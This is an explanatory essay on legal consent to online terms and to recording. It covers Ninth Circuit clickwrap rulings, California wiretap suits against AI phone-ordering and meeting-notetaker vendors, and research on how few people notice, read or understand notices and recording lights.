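Companies sometimes win despite using grey text. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ortiz v. University Credit Union* (2025), another unpublished ruling, Saray Ortiz opened a checking account online and later sued for discrimination when the credit union refused her a car loan. The web form showed "Member Agreement" in bold beside a checkbox, with a blue, underlined link to the agreement underneath. To continue, she had to tick the box and then press a button marked "Agree".

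The lower court had found this insufficient, partly because some of the wording was small and grey and the button was a few lines away from the link. The appeals court reversed. A customer who ignored the grey words would still have understood from the box and the button what the credit union was asking. In *Berman* and at SimpliSafe's checkout, by contrast, a customer who missed the small print would not have known there was anything to agree to.

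### When small differences decide the case

Judge Jay Bybee, who dissented in *Chabolla*, would have held that any one of the three screens was enough. The first screen had only 107 words, 18 of them in the sentence about the terms. He thought the majority had rejected designs nearly identical to ones the court had recently approved, and he warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results". Companies that had redesigned their pages in response to earlier rulings would now have to guess whether the new designs were enough.

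Courts have drawn some fine distinctions when applying the second part of the test. The table compares wording from *Berman*, *Chabolla* and the SimpliSafe case with wording from three 2024 cases that the Ninth Circuit discussed in *Chabolla*: *Keebaugh*, about a mobile game; *Patrick*, about an online shop; and *Mahram*, a California state case.

| Case | What the notice stated | What the button read | Did the click show assent? |
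|---|---|---|---|
| Berman | "I understand and agree" | "Continue" | No |
| Keebaugh | "By tapping 'Play' I agree" | "Play" | Yes |
| Patrick | Submitting an order means agreeing | "Place Order" | Yes |
| Mahram | "By signing up, you agree" | "Sign up with email" | Yes |
| Chabolla, second screen | "By signing up you agree" | "Continue" | No |
| Chabolla, third screen | "I agree" | "Redeem now" | No |
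| SimpliSafe, trial forms | "By submitting this number" | "Next" | No |

Most of these results follow from a simple rule that the notice must name the act the user performs. Patrick fits this rule less easily, as Bybee pointed out, because "submitting" an order and "placing" one are different words too. But people at a checkout probably wouldn't think of them as different acts, whereas giving one's name on the second of three screens might or might not be "signing up".

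In *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2025) thinks later rulings have borne out Bybee's warning. Within ten days in August 2025, the court upheld the terms of a dating site and a video service, and rejected those of the clothing retailer Lands' End because the link to them was broken. The video service had a blue link directly above its "Start subscription" button and the words "By clicking below, you agree". Goldman finds this page hard to distinguish from those that failed in *Chabolla* and *Godun*, and suspects the judges disagreed about how to apply the test. According to Melcher, Culp and Grandin, in *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, ClassPass had already asked for a rehearing, which the panel refused by two votes to one, with Bybee voting to grant it.

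The complaint about unpredictability is fair, but companies can avoid most of the risk by adding a box to tick. Goldman, who disagrees with the *Chabolla* majority, says one more click on the checkout page would have had minimal effect on sales. Bybee also accepted that a move to clickwrap might be good policy, though he thought the decision to require it belonged to legislatures. The uncertainty mainly affects businesses that want to bind customers legally without interrupting them to ask for agreement. Bolinger's principle about relying on weak signals of consent would also put the risk on those businesses.

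### Terms can bind people who never read them

None of these courts required proof that the customer had read the terms, because contract law's test of agreement is objective. Under the standard American statement of the rule, conduct counts as assent if the person intends the conduct and "knows or has reason to know" that the other side may take it as agreement. Ortiz could therefore have agreed to arbitrate by ticking the box without opening the link.

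The rule predates the internet. The Second Circuit cites a California case in which a driver was bound by the terms on an airport parking ticket because an ordinarily prudent person would have noticed them. If people could escape a contract by proving that they hadn't read it, careful readers would be worse off than careless ones, and nobody could rely on a signature. The court also describes an exception for documents that don't look like contracts and whose terms nobody has pointed out. Customers are therefore bound by unread terms if they had reason to know about them, but they don't have to search a page for terms they had no reason to expect.

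Courts therefore treat consent as an outward act, as some philosophers do, and come close to Edward's view that people can consent unintentionally. They also rely heavily on an imaginary person, the reasonably prudent internet user. Bybee assumes this user has seen "Terms of Use" everywhere and would notice them again. Goldman replies that people stop noticing such notices because they see them constantly. Judges settle the matter by examining screenshots, but finding out how many real customers notice the words would require studies of actual readers.

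### From contracts to personal data

Several of these disputes were about personal data. The Netscape users alleged that SmartDownload secretly reported to the company which files they downloaded. The plaintiffs in *Berman* had received marketing calls and texts that they said they never agreed to. In *Massel v. SuccessfulMatch*, one of the August 2025 rulings that Goldman describes, a user of the dating site Millionaire Match sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The Ninth Circuit held that he had accepted the site's terms by ticking a box. The court was deciding whether his claim belonged in arbitration, not whether the company had obeyed the biometric law.

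Accepting a website's terms can greatly affect people's privacy without being consent to any use of their data. An arbitration clause may keep a complaint about face data out of open court, and a class waiver may leave each person to pursue a small claim alone, but neither makes the collection lawful.

A contract can be valid and still not meet a privacy statute's test for consent. California's wiretapping law requires consent before recording starts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Timing Is Everything*, which discusses an unpublished Ninth Circuit ruling on website recording. A customer who accepts a site's terms at the end of a form may have made a valid contract, but too late to consent to what the site recorded while they were typing. The content of the notice also matters. In Calhoun v. Google (2024), a case about data from the Chrome browser, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a reasonable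 user reading Google's disclosures would have understood that they were agreeing to the disputed collection.

A single act can also cover more when accepting a contract than when consenting to the use of data. A customer who accepts a set of terms normally accepts all of them, and one form committed Schlueter-Beckner to an arbitration rule several steps away. Under guidance such as the OAIC's, consent to the use of data has to be specific. The ClassPass sentence "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" combined both kinds of agreement, and even a perfectly designed version would not have shown that a customer agreed to any particular use described in the policy.

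These cases are also about customers, whereas a camera or recording tool captures people who have no dealings with the company, and a customer's click does not commit them to its terms. Christopher Specht, the named plaintiff in the Netscape case, was one such bystander. He never used SmartDownload, but he ran a website from which other people downloaded files, and he alleged that Netscape's software intercepted information about those downloads. Netscape argued that its licence required him to arbitrate too, because he might have earned commission from the downloads. The Second Circuit rejected this as "too tenuous and speculative".

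The two-part test also leaves out what a person loses by refusing, which was the main problem with the supermarket's sign. A large notice at the entrance that read "By entering you agree to face scanning" might well be conspicuous, and it would name the act that counted as agreement. Whether the shopper could get food elsewhere would not affect the result. Courts deal with unfairness separately, and can strike down terms that are unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed on someone with little real choice. The SimpliSafe plaintiffs made that argument against the arbitration clause in the lower court and lost.

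Shops and event organisers can still learn about proof from these rulings. Websites can keep a copy of each page and a log of who clicked what, as the National Law Review advises. SimpliSafe lost part of its case because it could not show which of two notices its customers had been shown. A shop's customers don't click an "Agree" button, and if only one of its three entrances has a sign, the shop would usually have similar difficulty showing who passed it.

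## Does a notice count as consent to being recorded or tracked?

American wiretap law requires consent to the recording itself, and a customer does not necessarily give that by accepting a website's terms. Still, courts have accepted notice as consent more often under wiretap law than in any other area of law. When a bank or an airline tells callers that "this call may be recorded", courts commonly treat those who stay on the line as having agreed.

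### One party or everybody on the call

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one party to it consents, so it lets people record their own phone calls without telling anyone. Bleicher and Landis explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026) that this permission does not cover anyone who intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy).

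Most states have a similar rule, but California and a minority of others require everyone in the conversation to consent. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a case about AI phone ordering, the federal district court for northern California set out the two most relevant sections of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act. Section 631 applies to anyone who learns the contents of a communication in transit "without the consent of all parties". Section 632 applies to anyone who uses a device to record or eavesdrop on a "confidential communication" without everyone's consent. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* puts damages at $5,000 per violation under the California act, and at $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater, under the federal act.

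In a state that requires only one party's consent, someone who records a conversation with a colleague doesn't legally need the colleague's agreement or a notice. California requires the colleague's consent too, and the easiest way to claim it is to announce the recording.

### Staying on the line

In Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney (2006), California clients sued a brokerage whose staff in Atlanta had recorded their calls without telling them. The California Supreme Court said that a business could comply with state law by telling callers at the start that it would record them, because anyone who objected could then end the call. Paul Hastings, in *AI Transcription Tools*, cites a later California appeal, Rojas v. HSBC (2023), in which claims over recorded calls failed because of implied consent.

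An announcement that a call is being recorded is much better evidence of agreement than a sign at a shop door. Every caller hears it before the conversation starts and knows they can refuse by hanging up. Most of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent are therefore easy to meet. The difficult one concerns what callers lose by refusing, since someone who rings their insurer about a burst pipe cannot easily hang up, and the insurer may record all its lines.

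Under section 632, though, an announcement can protect a company even if the caller doesn't agree to be recorded. The section covers only "confidential" conversations, and a conversation isn't confidential if the people in it may reasonably expect that someone may overhear or record it. A caller who hears the announcement, tells the agent "I don't agree to that", and keeps talking while the company records would probably still lose a claim under section 632, because the announcement gave them reason to expect a recording. Section 631 is not limited to confidential communications, so a company that relies on an announcement there has to show that the caller consented.

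### What a reasonable user would understand

When people browse the web, the only notice they get is often a privacy policy. In 2020 a group of Chrome users who had chosen not to sync the browser with their Google accounts sued Google under California's Invasion of Privacy Act and other laws. Google had stated in its Chrome Privacy Notice that it would receive the personal information held in the browser only if users turned on sync. According to the plaintiffs, Chrome sent Google their browsing history, cookie identifiers and IP addresses anyway.

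Google did not deny collecting the data, but replied that the users had accepted its general Privacy Policy, which disclosed that it collects information when people visit websites that use its advertising services. The trial court held a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing, with expert witnesses, on whether the collection was "browser-agnostic", meaning that Google would have received the same data from any browser. The court found that this was true of nearly all the data, applied the general policy instead of the Chrome notice, and ruled for Google.

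The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Milan Smith wrote in *Patrick Calhoun v. Google LLC* (2024) that the trial court should have asked what a reasonable user reading the disclosures would think they were agreeing to. This user is a member of the general public without "the skill of an experienced business lawyer". Few such users know what data other browsers send to Google, and Google's disclosures did not depend on what those browsers send.

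Under the rules in Smith, consent can be implied but must be actual. The disclosures must explicitly notify users of the practice, and consent covers only that practice or substantially the same one. The company must prove all this. If a reasonable user could plausibly read the disclosures as not revealing the practice, the company has not shown consent.

The appeals court sent the case back for trial on whether the Chrome users had consented, because it held that a reasonable user might have understood the disclosures either way. A June order in *Calhoun v. Google* (2026) records that the trial court then refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because questions about each person's consent would outweigh the questions they had in common, and that the plaintiffs decided to continue individually. Google's users had not all received the same notices. Only some of the plaintiffs, for example,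 had agreed to a 2016 banner about browsing data. A company with several overlapping notices may therefore struggle to prove consent but still benefit if the confusion means users have to sue one at a time.

### When a definition is enough

Five months before *Calhoun*, three other judges of the same court ruled for Google in *Hammerling v. Google, LLC* (2024). The plaintiffs complained that the company tracked how owners of Android phones used other companies' apps. Google had disclosed in its Privacy Policy that it collects data about activity on "apps that use" its services, which it defined elsewhere in the policy to include the Android operating system. Every app on an Android phone uses Android, so the disclosure covered every app.

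The lower court had thought that a consumer might equally take the phrase to mean apps that require people to sign in to Google. The appeals judges disagreed, holding that an express definition in a contract governs even if it departs from what people expect, and that the policy disclosed the tracking "unambiguously". This ruling defeated the claims for fraud and breach of contract. It also defeated the claims for invasion of privacy, because users could not reasonably expect privacy in data that Google had told them it collected.

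The ruling is unpublished, and it does not decide what counts as consent under the wiretap statute, because the plaintiffs did not appeal the dismissal of their wiretap claim. The privacy claims failed because of what Google had told its users, so the court did not need to find that either woman had agreed to anything. An announcement can defeat a claim under section 632 in much the same way.

*Hammerling* is hard to reconcile with *Calhoun*'s reasonable user. Its reading requires looking up a defined term and applying it to a phrase elsewhere in the document, which lawyers do routinely but few phone owners would try. Smith distinguished *Hammerling* because its plaintiffs had not pointed to a more specific Google policy that seemed to promise the opposite. That explains the different results, but it gives companies a reason to avoid specific reassurances. Under both rulings, they are safest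 publishing one broad policy, even though ordinary readers are most likely to understand a short, specific statement.

Companies have continued to win with this defence. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026) describes a failed suit over tracking on food bank websites and concludes that courts will still accept consent through a privacy policy at an early stage of a case. In September 2026 a Californian judge dismissed a claim that Meta had secretly captured Facebook users' voiceprints. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge found that the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up. The plaintiffs in these cases had visited the website or opened the account themselves, but systems that listen to conversations also record people who have done neither.

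### An AI that answers for the restaurant

Eliza Taylor, of Oakland, California, phoned a Domino's to order a pizza. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave it her name, address and credit card details. By her account, ConverseNow, a company that handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants, had redirected the call to its own servers, and the voice was its software. ConverseNow disclosed in its privacy policy that it used such information to improve its "ordering platform, advertisements, products, and services", but someone who thinks she is talking to Domino's has no reason to look for that policy.

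ConverseNow could not point to a notice on the call, so it argued that it was merely a tool of Domino's and did not need Taylor's consent. Section 631 does not apply to the parties to a conversation, and two older California cases help show who counts as a party. In Rogers v. Ulrich, a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to others. He had not broken the law, because the other person knew he was listening. In Ribas v. Clark, a woman asked someone to listen in secretly on a call with her former husband, and the listener could be liable as an "unannounced second auditor".

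Courts disagree about how to decide whether an AI vendor is more like a tape recorder or a secret listener. Some treat the vendor as an extension of its customer unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Others treat it as a separate listener if it is merely capable of using the data that way. Judge Susan Illston preferred the capability test in Taylor's case, and found it easy to apply because ConverseNow had advertised that its system learns from the millions of conversations it processes each month.

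The company also argued that the call was not confidential, because "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston replied that Taylor was concerned about her personal and financial details, and that sharing them was enough to allege a confidential conversation.

Judge Illston let the case proceed in August 2025, but she did not find that ConverseNow had broken the law. When a company asks a court to dismiss a complaint, the judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would support a plausible claim.

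### Otter's notetaker

Otter.ai sells a meeting assistant that records and transcribes video calls. *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* combines four proposed class actions that people recorded by the assistant brought in 2025, in the same court as Taylor's. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) summarises their complaint. They allege that the assistant automatically joins meetings on Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, records the conversation, takes screenshots and sends everything to Otter's servers. They also allege that it makes voiceprints, which are biometric templates of people's voices, to identify the same speakers at other meetings, and that Otter uses the recordings and transcripts to train its speech recognition and other AI models.

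How much people learn about this depends on their role in the meeting. The account holder accepts Otter's terms, which include an instruction to "make sure you have the necessary permissions". According to the complaint, as described in *Notetaker App in Litigation Crosshairs* (National Law Review, 2025), Otter may also ask the host for consent but does not ask other participants. They may see the notetaker among the participants. Otter can also email them in advance, but according to Jackson's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* (2025), this option is off by default.

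Otter discloses the training only in its privacy policy, and even a careful reader might miss how long it keeps the data. One clause lets Otter retain information for as long as its purposes require, and a separate passage lists training as one of those purposes. As ZwillGen points out, training has no real end date, so a reader has to connect the two passages to discover that Otter might keep a conversation indefinitely. Another participant's notetaker recorded the lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account.

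Otter argued that it was acting for the meeting host and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee rejected both arguments at this stage and let the main claims continue. The table draws on accounts by O'Connell and by MLex in *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Continues | Otter may have had a tortious purpose, so one party's consent may not be enough |
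| California's wiretapping law, core claim | Continues for every Californian plaintiff | Otter plausibly acted as a third party, because it kept the data to train its own models |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Continues | The plaintiffs alleged that Otter captured their voiceprints |
| Federal and state computer-access laws | Dismissed | The plaintiffs did not show the kind of loss these laws require |
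| Invasion of privacy | Continues for one plaintiff only | That plaintiff described a call with a medical provider; the others called theirs "sensitive" without giving enough detail |

The plaintiffs may amend most of the dismissed claims. They may also try to prove that Otter.ai was a third-party eavesdropper. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) correctly explains that the judge found only that the complaint plausibly alleged this. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling when it describes the court as "holding that Otter.ai was a third-party eavesdropper".

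None of these accounts reports a ruling on whether people consented if they saw the notetaker and stayed in the meeting. Otter would have a reasonable argument that they did, since someone who sees that a notetaker has joined and keeps talking looks a lot like a caller who stays on the line after an announcement that the call is being recorded.

But a name in a list of participants is much easier to miss than a spoken message, especially in a large meeting or when the notetaker joins after people have started talking. Refusing can also be harder. Some AI notetakers let any participant pause or stop the transcription, while others let only the host or subscriber do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*. With the second kind, a junior employee who objects has to challenge whoever is running the meeting or leave. Staying would also not satisfy the Illinois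 law, which requires a written release for voiceprints.

Sam Liang, Otter's chief executive, said in an October 2025 interview quoted by UC Today that people who want AI's help "need to put AI in the meetings". That is a fair point about the person who invited the notetaker, but it doesn't apply to Brewer, who had not asked for its help.

### Granola and the invisible notetaker

Granola, another AI notetaker, takes audio directly from its user's microphone and computer speakers instead of joining the meeting. In Chamberlain v. Granola, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates to late July 2026, a plaintiff from Florida alleges that the app secretly intercepted her conversation. According to Bleicher and Landis, the complaint says Granola advertises that other participants won't know the software is there. The app can post a message in the meeting chat or add a watermark to the user's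 video, but only if the user turns these features on.

If the user neither turns on a notice nor mentions the app, the other participants' silence cannot show agreement, because they have nothing to respond to. The complaint also alleges that Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some subscription plans. Only account holders can opt out, and even for them, Granola "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used" before they did so, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

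Granola's defenders could reply that people have always taken notes in meetings without asking permission, and that anyone who speaks in one accepts that others may write down what they say. This is a good argument for an app that keeps the transcript on its user's computer. It is weaker if a company receives the conversation and can learn from it, because what the other participants say then reaches an outsider they weren't told about, as well as the colleague taking notes.

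The federal claim faces a different obstacle, since the person running Granola has consented and one party's consent is normally enough. The plaintiff relies on the exception for crimes and torts, arguing that it applies because Granola violated California's law and other laws. But the exception requires a wrong that is independent of the interception. If recording people without their consent counted as that wrong, one party's consent would rarely be enough. The plaintiff has a stronger argument if the separate wrong is what the company does with the conversation afterwards. These are still allegations, whereas a judge has found a similar theory plausible in the Otter case.

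### What "this call will be recorded" leaves out

Thompson v. SoundHound AI is a better test of notice than Taylor's case, because the plaintiff did hear an announcement that her call to a Chipotle restaurant "will be recorded". According to her complaint, which Bleicher and Landis summarise, a voice agent from the AI company SoundHound then took her name and credit card details, and the company kept the information to improve its own models. She argues that the announcement gave her no notice that another company was receiving the conversation and using it for its own purposes.

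Under the rules in *Calhoun*, there is a strong argument that a caller who is told about recording has not consented to a software company building products from the conversation. A caller who hears that a restaurant will record the call probably expects it to use the recording to check an order or settle a complaint, which is not "substantially the same conduct". Many businesses announce that they record calls "for training purposes", but callers have heard those words for years and would probably take them to mean training staff.

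SoundHound could answer that everyone knows businesses use contractors, and that contractors naturally learn from their work. It could also cite *Hammerling*, where the plaintiffs objected that Google used their data to develop competing products. The judges held that this use fitted "comfortably" within Google's statements that it might use data to improve its services and develop new ones. But Google relied on its own users' acceptance of its policy, and Thompson had accepted nothing from SoundHound. She cites SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company uses conversations for its own purposes and is therefore more than the restaurant's tool.

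A vendor can also win in court when the caller has not consented. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed Lisota v. Heartland Dental. The plaintiff alleged that RingCentral's phone service had used AI to transcribe calls to dental clinics and analyse callers' sentiment without their knowledge. The claim failed because of an exception for what communications companies do in the ordinary course of business, which applies whether or not callers know. The plaintiff sued only under the federal act and not under a state law such as California's, according to an earlier review by Holland & Knight (2026).

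Where the law requires everyone's consent, a vendor that wants to learn from calls needs a fuller announcement that names the vendor, explains that it will use the conversation to improve its own AI, and offers another way to order, such as speaking to staff. O'Connell similarly advises financial advisers who use notetakers to make a standard statement before each call that names the tool and gives people a real chance to decline. The vendor could instead give up its own use of the data. If its contract and its software both prevented that use, it would have a much better claim to be the restaurant's tape recorder, and a plain recording announcement would describe most of what happens to the call.

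## How many people notice, read and understand notices?

Judges ask what a reasonable user would notice and understand, and they can hold customers to terms they never read. Over the past two decades, researchers have studied what people actually do with notices. They have tracked shoppers' browsers, invented a social network whose terms required members to give up their children, and quizzed parents on a privacy policy they had just scrolled through.

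A notice fails if people don't see it, don't read it, don't understand it, or can't act on what they learn. Whether a change to the notice helps depends on which of these went wrong. A bigger sign may help a shopper who walked past the old one, but it won't help a pensioner who read the old one and has no other supermarket to go to.

### Who reads terms online?

The best evidence on reading comes from browsing records. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

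Bakos and colleagues (2009) describe the method in detail in an earlier version of the paper, which uses data on 45,091 households and 66 companies. The households belonged to a research panel and had installed software that recorded every page they visited and how long they stayed. The researchers left out companies that made buyers click "I agree", so shoppers in the study could always ignore the licence. Anyone who had the licence open for at least one second counted as a reader. Even so, people opened it in only 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. Among shoppers who reached the checkout, the share was 0.17%. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, but a typical licence takes eight to ten minutes to read.

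The panel members were doing their own shopping, so they weren't trying to please an experimenter. But the records date from January 2007 and concern software licences, and some shoppers may have known the terms from an earlier purchase. The finding is strong evidence about optional links, the kind of notice courts call browsewrap, but weaker evidence about notices that people have to get past before they can have what they want.

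Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, tested notices of that second kind. They invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let people accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% took it. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. One clause, quoted in Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network. Another let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. About 93% of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

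In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, surveyed in 2017. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms requiring them to hand over a kidney or another "redundant organ". The policy also allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time, and 91.4% accepted it. Yet in a survey that the researchers cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, so self-reports are evidently a poor guide to whether people read them.

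The participants may have had little reason to care, since they were only filling in a survey. The researchers had told the older group that they could delete their accounts afterwards, and no court would enforce a clause about kidneys. But customers of a real shop behaved in much the same way. *Informed Consent* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025; first published in 2015) describes a British online store whose terms gave it an option on each customer's immortal soul. Customers who opted out could get a £5 voucher, but few did, and the store acquired 7,500 souls under those terms.

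### Why people skip notices

Skipping notices is usually sensible. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated in 2008 how long an American internet user would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. The sum is simple:

hours per year = number of different sites × minutes per policy ÷ 60

The median privacy policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. People visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take about 244 hours a year. That is 40 minutes a day, when the average person spent 72 minutes a day online. Varying the assumed policy length and number of sites gave a range of 181 to 304 hours a year.

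The number of sites is the least certain input, because nobody had measured it over a whole year and the researchers had to scale it up from monthly figures. They also noted that companies that merge may share one policy, which would reduce the total. But they left out the time people would need to compare rival sites and choose the one with the best terms. A later figure from NordVPN, a company that sells privacy software, is less useful. GovTech's *How long would it take to actually read all those privacy policies?* reports the company's figure as 47 hours a month to read the policies of the 20 most-visited websites, or well over two hours each.

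These sums may weaken the argument that people can fairly be held to what they could have read. A court looking at one contract can reasonably expect the customer to spend ten minutes reading it. But nobody can do that for every site they visit, so a rule that seems fair in each case may be unreasonable when every organisation relies on it.

### Do readers understand?

Recent evidence doesn't show that habits have improved. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) asked people how often they accept terms before reading them, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"), and the average answer was 7.06. Motivation to read privacy policies averaged only 4.08 on a similar scale. People tend to overstate how much they read, so their actual habits may be worse.

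Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested whether parents understood a privacy policy. They asked 293 parents of children aged three to eight to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Every parent had to scroll to the end of the same policy, shown in one of six designs. They then took a six-question quiz, without being able to look back at the policy, and needed five correct answers to pass.

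Parents who saw the policy as plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and 17.4% passed. Yet 81.5% of the group said they felt they understood the app's privacy terms. If these parents had ticked a box reading "I have read and understood", many would therefore have believed the statement, but it would have been false for most of them.

In three of the six groups, parents could agree to the policy whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed, 107 agreed, and so did 31 of the 32 who passed. Their agreement was therefore almost no evidence that they understood the terms.

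The researchers had shown these parents the correct answers before asking for a decision, so those who failed knew more when they agreed than their scores suggest. Perhaps nearly everybody found the terms acceptable, but learning that they had misread the policy still put hardly anyone off. The quiz measured short-term memory as well as understanding, and the app was hypothetical. Of the 1,207 people who began the study, 914 did not finish, and most of those left near the start.

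### Who notices a recording light or a camera sign?

Results about web pages do not apply directly to a light or a sign on a wall. A sign may have only a dozen words, so reading it takes almost no time, but people can walk past without looking at it.

The clearest measurements concern webcams. *Somebody's Watching Me?*, by Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, found that 45% of participants noticed the light beside a laptop's camera when they were working on the computer, but only 5% did when they sat at the computer and worked on paper. When the researchers added a symbol to the screen, the shares rose to 93% and 59%. Participants were facing the device, which is close to the best case for noticing a small light.

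The light on camera glasses works as notice only if strangers see it and understand it. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that the small white light on Ray-Ban's camera glasses is imperceptible in bright places and meaningless to people who don't know the product. In the YouTube videos analysed in *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), wearers of a later model also found the light hard to see by day, and many bystanders did not know what it was for, partly because they expected a blinking red light. One wearer reported that covering the light did not stop the recording.

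Bystanders who notice a light may still not understand it. Snapchat's Spectacles had a ring of lights that lit up during recording. A wearer quoted in *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) recalled that people in most clips were asking "What's that light?"

Most of the evidence on smart glasses comes from wearers. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes interviews and diaries in which 15 wearers said that glare, distance and crowds could hide the recording light from others. According to the survey, such accounts can't replace measurements of how often bystanders detect a recording. Any percentage quoted for glasses would therefore be less reliable than the 45% for webcams.

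Blind people and people with low vision are much less likely than sighted people to notice a camera. In a survey for *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), 70% to 90% of sighted people said they could at least sometimes tell when someone was using a camera, unless it was built into glasses. People with low vision mostly answered "sometimes" or "seldom", and blind participants were less able to tell than those with low vision.

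People may also doubt a light even when they notice it. According to *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), many laptop owners cover their webcams with tape or a slider because they have heard that hackers can switch off the light. In an earlier experiment described in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), participants strongly preferred a physical shutter to a status light. A closed shutter is reassuring because anyone can see that it blocks the lens, whereas someone relying on a light has to trust the manufacturer.

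People who are comfortable with a camera may change their minds when they learn what its software does. *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) asked people about a wearable camera that helps blind users, then showed them a video explaining that it detects visual attributes of passers-by. More participants were uncomfortable with the camera after the video, even though its purpose was to assist disabled people. Those who changed their minds had at first accepted it as an ordinary camera. A shop may therefore be wrong to treat customers' calm acceptance of its cameras as acceptance of face recognition.

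There is very little evidence about signs in shops and streets, and there seems to be no good count of how many customers notice a face recognition sign, let alone understand it. *An examination of applicability of face recognition sensors in public facilities* (2020) describes a Japanese trial with a suitable layout for such a count. For three months, face sensors operated at the entrances to a town hall and a public bathhouse, and in the bathhouse's souvenir shop. The researchers put up posters, marked the area the sensors covered, and signposted another route for people who wanted to avoid it. In a layout like this, someone standing beyond the sensors could ask visitors whether they had seen the poster and what they thought it meant, and count how many took the other route. A shop that says its customers know about its scanning should be able to produce figures like these.

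### Understanding without being able to act

Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks it only a slight exaggeration to say that people don't read privacy policies, wouldn't understand them if they did, and wouldn't act if they understood. He says they wouldn't act because people tend to prefer an immediate benefit, such as getting into a website, to avoiding a distant harm, and because many sites let people in only if they accept tracking.

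These reasons differ in how much they matter for consent. Someone who understands the terms and could easily refuse, but can't be bothered to, is at least close to agreeing, while a person who needs the service is in the position of Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.

Bystanders often want to avoid being recorded but lack the means. Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders in China. Bystanders expected significantly more prior consent and control over sharing than wearers were willing to offer, and in sensitive settings 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. Engineers have proposed tools such as infrared lights that blind a camera and markers that signal it to stop recording, but a bystander would have to carry the lights in case they met a camera, and the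 markers work only if the manufacturer has chosen to support them.

### From 10,000 visitors to 600

Even when most people complete each step, the share who complete all of them can be much smaller. This table uses invented rates to illustrate this for 10,000 people who come to a shop with a face recognition sign at the door.

| Step | Share of the people who got this far | People left |
|---|---|---|
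| Notice the sign | 40% | 4,000 |
| Read it | 50% | 2,000 |
| Understand what the system does | 50% | 1,000 |
| Could refuse without serious loss | 60% | 600 |

None of these rates is terrible, yet only 600 of the 10,000 visitors (6%) both knew what the system did and had a real choice about it. Some of those 600 will choose to leave. If 60 do, 9,940 people walk in, and a shop that relied on its sign would count them all as having agreed, although at most 540 were in a position to agree.

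If everybody noticed a larger sign and the other rates stayed the same, the 600 would rise to 1,500. If everybody also read and understood it, the number would be 6,000. The other 4,000 would know what was happening to them but have no good way to avoid it.

To do this calculation with real figures, a shop would need to measure each rate among the people who had passed the previous step. Multiplying the 45% who noticed a webcam light by the 17% who passed a quiz on a policy would not give the answer, because the notices and the people were different. The quiz result also includes parents who scrolled to the end without reading, so it doesn't measure understanding among readers alone.

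### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

Some economists and lawyers think it doesn't matter much if most people skip the terms. In a competitive market, they argue, a seller that offers bad terms will lose the customers who read them, and if it can't tell who those customers are, it has to offer good terms to everyone. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this "informed minority" argument in 1979. The judge in the *ProCD* case relied on similar reasoning when he enforced a software licence, and wrote that competition among vendors "is how consumers are protected in a market economy".

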